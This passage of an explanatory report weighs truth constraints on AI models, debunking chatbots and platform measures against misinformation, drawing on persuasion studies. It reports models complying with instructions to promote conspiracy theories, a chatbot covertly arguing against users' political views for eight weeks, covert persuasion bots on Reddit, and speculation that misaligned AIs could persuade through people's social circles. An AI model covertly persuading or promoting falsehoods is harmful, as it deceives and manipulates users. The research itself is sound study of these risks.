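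These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they come from separate samples and the corrections were compulsory and came within minutes. If a later or less thorough correction worked only half as well, it would have to reach 95% of misled people to match the universal constraint. The formula also treats the people who receive corrections as typical, but those who look for one may have been the least convinced. And 11.9 points may be too low for newer models, since Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

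### How many conversations a constraint could cover

Developers have not agreed on a common rule. When Costello and colleagues told four recent models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 did so in 21% of conversations, while the other three did so in 88% to 97%. If each model accounted for a quarter of all misleading conversations and only one had a truth constraint, the average rise in belief would be 10.1 points, slightly below the 11.9 points with no constraint.

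The average rise in belief also depends on what the covered model does instead of misleading people. If it argued back as GPT-5.2 did, a 14-point fall in belief would replace k in the calculation. Covering a quarter of conversations would then bring the average rise down to 5.4 points, which is better than constraining 60% and correcting 20%. This calculation mixes different models and samples, but it suggests that a developer can reduce false belief more with a model that rebuts a falsehood than with one that argues for it more carefully.

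Against deliberate propaganda, however, coverage could be close to zero, because operators can switch to any capable model that complies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, in a side experiment for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A single conversation with it moved people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. An operator blocked from using Claude would therefore keep roughly two-thirds of the effect, and chance could explain part of the difference between the models.

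Coverage could be much higher for chatbots that mislead people without anyone intending it, for instance by agreeing with a user's suspicions. Users in these cases haven't sought out a model that will lie, so a few large developers could probably protect most of them.

### Who receives a correction

Few users of debunking chatbots seem to be the people who most need them. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that teachers have used the public version of the chatbot in lessons on critical thinking. Costello recommends it for finding one's own blind spots, or as an outside mediator when someone else makes a doubtful claim. American University mentions ordinary visitors who came to test it on their favorite theories. Some of these people may be believers, but a pupil doing an assignment or a visitor trying to catch the chatbot in a mistake has a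 reason to use it, unlike someone who has just been persuaded and sees no need to check.

Vice reports that DebunkBot's creators have considered taking the chatbot to believers, by sharing it in forums where conspiracy theories thrive or buying advertisements beside search results about those theories. Search advertisements might work on people who are still curious, but a committed believer is more likely to distrust a link to a chatbot with that name.

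Public posts are easier to answer, but coverage there is low as well. On X, 7% of the questioned posts that Grok judged false displayed a Community Note. If corrections reached 7% of misled people, the average rise in the worked example would fall only from 11.9 to 10.8 points. The share of readers who see a note could be higher than 7%, since notes on popular posts have large audiences.

A correction also addresses only one claim at a time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in the misinformation they discussed, but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. The same person could later be misled just as easily about something else and would need another correction. A truth constraint applies to every claim a model makes, including claims fact-checkers have not yet seen.

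### Combining modest measures on a platform

Timing matters more on a public platform, where each person who shares a false story exposes others to it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulated several responses using 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election.

They adapted a model of infectious disease and ran it in five-minute steps. Each story has a level of "virality", roughly how visible it is across the site. Virality rises when people post about the story, especially people with many followers, and otherwise decays. The expected number of posts in the next five minutes grows exponentially with virality, so a small reduction can have a large effect. For example, if virality has raised posting to 148 times the baseline rate, cutting virality by a tenth lowers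 that to 90 times.

| Simulated measure | Fall in posts about false stories |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything about a story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Persuade everyone to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
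| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The modest combination did nearly as well as deleting every post about every false story after four hours, which no platform could do. It slowed only 5% of the content after two hours and removed a fifth of that (1% of the total) two hours later. It also included existing bans, the three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers, and an assumed 10% fall in sharing. The stronger version doubled several of these measures and halved the response times, but reduced posts by only about 10 percentage points more.

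Much of the benefit probably came from the 10% fall in sharing, because it applied to everyone at once. The researchers had in mind prompts that encourage people to think about accuracy. These are closer to warnings than to restriction or counterspeech, and they don't require anyone to decide which posts are false.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not simulate corrections, but in their model a Community Note would act something like a cut in virality, since people share a post less once a note appears. Notes usually take hours, though, and delay made removal less effective in the model. Removal prevented nearly all of a story's posts when it came at 30 minutes, but little more than half when it came at four hours.

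Nobody has tested the combination on a real platform. The model reproduced the original volume of posts well, but that is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people might respond to the measures in ways the data could not show. For instance, they could post screenshots or have an AI reword a deleted message. The paper's estimate that the bans Twitter imposed in early 2021 would have cut posts by 30% also looks wrong as printed, because it falls outside its own margin of error, 10.2% to 22.7%. The model also counts only posts and doesn't measure how many people believed them.

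### When persuaders compete

People may hear from both a misleading AI and a correcting one, and the order could matter. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), AI models argued opposite sides before a judge, and when they took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. This is mildly encouraging for counterspeech, which normally comes second, but a debate judge always hears both sides, and someone in a private chat may not. The models were also more persuasive when defending positions they already favored, though their arguments for the other side tended to be rated higher in quality.

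Costello and colleagues think debunking may have an advantage over promotion because of what people share afterwards. In their study of mock social media posts, debunking lowered the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one opposing the theory by 22.2 points. Promotion raised the share willing to post in support by less than 9 points with every model tested. If real users behaved this way, corrected people would pass on the correction more often than misled people passed on the falsehood, and counterspeech would reach people who had never talked to the chatbot.

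But each participant first heard from only one side, so the study didn't show which AI people would choose to talk to or believe when both were available. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the further difficulty that opposing AIs may not be in a position to catch each other's lies.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is harder. Experiments remove that difficulty by paying people to talk. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the researchers who ran the large British experiments also noted that long, information-dense conversations may be both the most persuasive and the hardest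 to bring about in real life.

Getting people's attention also adds to the cost of persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But Hedrih (2026) writes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign might persuade its first few thousand voters cheaply and then struggle to find more who will talk to a chatbot.

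Velez and colleagues measured the gap directly. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view, as in a typical survey experiment.

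Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects equaled shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason was lack of opportunity. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers tried to create more openings. Five weeks into the experiment, when only a third of users had encountered it, they added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Other political subjects would have been harder to bring up, since immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the site and abortion in 0.04%.

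The hidden arguments were also weak. Among people who received at least one because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in hidden conversations and 212 in open ones. More of these brief mentions didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often, but their views didn't shift any further.

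A company that tried harder would risk losing customers. Even with these restrained instructions, users found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment may overstate or understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they only gave the chatbot instructions. A determined company could train a model to persuade or feed it biased sources, which might have a larger effect.

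*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% of those targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average shift across all those targeted would have been 0.17 points. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and did worse in key races than the polls had predicted.

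The response rate is good evidence that reach is a problem. The polling argument is much weaker, because polls can miss for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. AI-made advertisements also differ from the conversations in the experiments. Tadepalli calls foreign influence operations "hilariously" ineffective, citing OpenAI's first report on them, in which none scored above 2 out of 6 for spread. The two campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread further, though probably not because of AI.

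Experiments might also underestimate AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that contractors working for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the bots in the covert Zurich experiment on Reddit reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose. The Reddit result does show persuasion outside the laboratory, but members of that forum invite counterarguments, so Simon's problem of getting attention hardly arises there. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

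A more serious objection is that an AI needn't persuade someone through conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that it could influence a person's allies and social media instead, and that people might be unable to avoid this. The evidence from single conversations and eight-week trials doesn't rule this out. People are also turning to chatbots for more of their daily decisions, which will create opportunities for persuasion that did not exist in 2026.

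### The same limits on counterspeech

Simon expects the attention problem to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill". The people in the debunking experiments were also paid to read long replies about one subject. A health ministry that slipped 54 words about vaccine safety into conversations about recipes would probably change few minds and might annoy people, as the basic income chatbot did. Both sides could also struggle to persuade regular users, since Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction than people who used AI less. Trust in AI, however, made people easier to persuade.

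In the worked example, shrinking b, k and d by the same proportion changes the size of every result but not how they compare, so corrections would still match a universal constraint at about 48%. Counterspeech is at a disadvantage, however, because c also depends on attention. People have to notice and read a correction after already giving time to the misleading conversation, whereas a truth constraint requires nothing from the user. If misled people answered a debunking chatbot as rarely as voters answered the campaign's texts, the average rise in belief would fall only from 11.9 to 11.6 points.

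Counterspeech has one advantage when people request it. A person who asks a chatbot whether a story is true has chosen the subject and is already paying attention, so the chatbot can give a full answer. A hidden persuader has to wait for an opening and keep its argument short. Requested corrections should therefore keep more of the effect measured in the laboratory when used outside it than hidden persuasion does, although they don't reach people who never ask.

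Another way around the problem is to assign the conversation. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Teachers who use DebunkBot in class assign counterspeech in much the same way, but a health ministry can't require adults to have these conversations.
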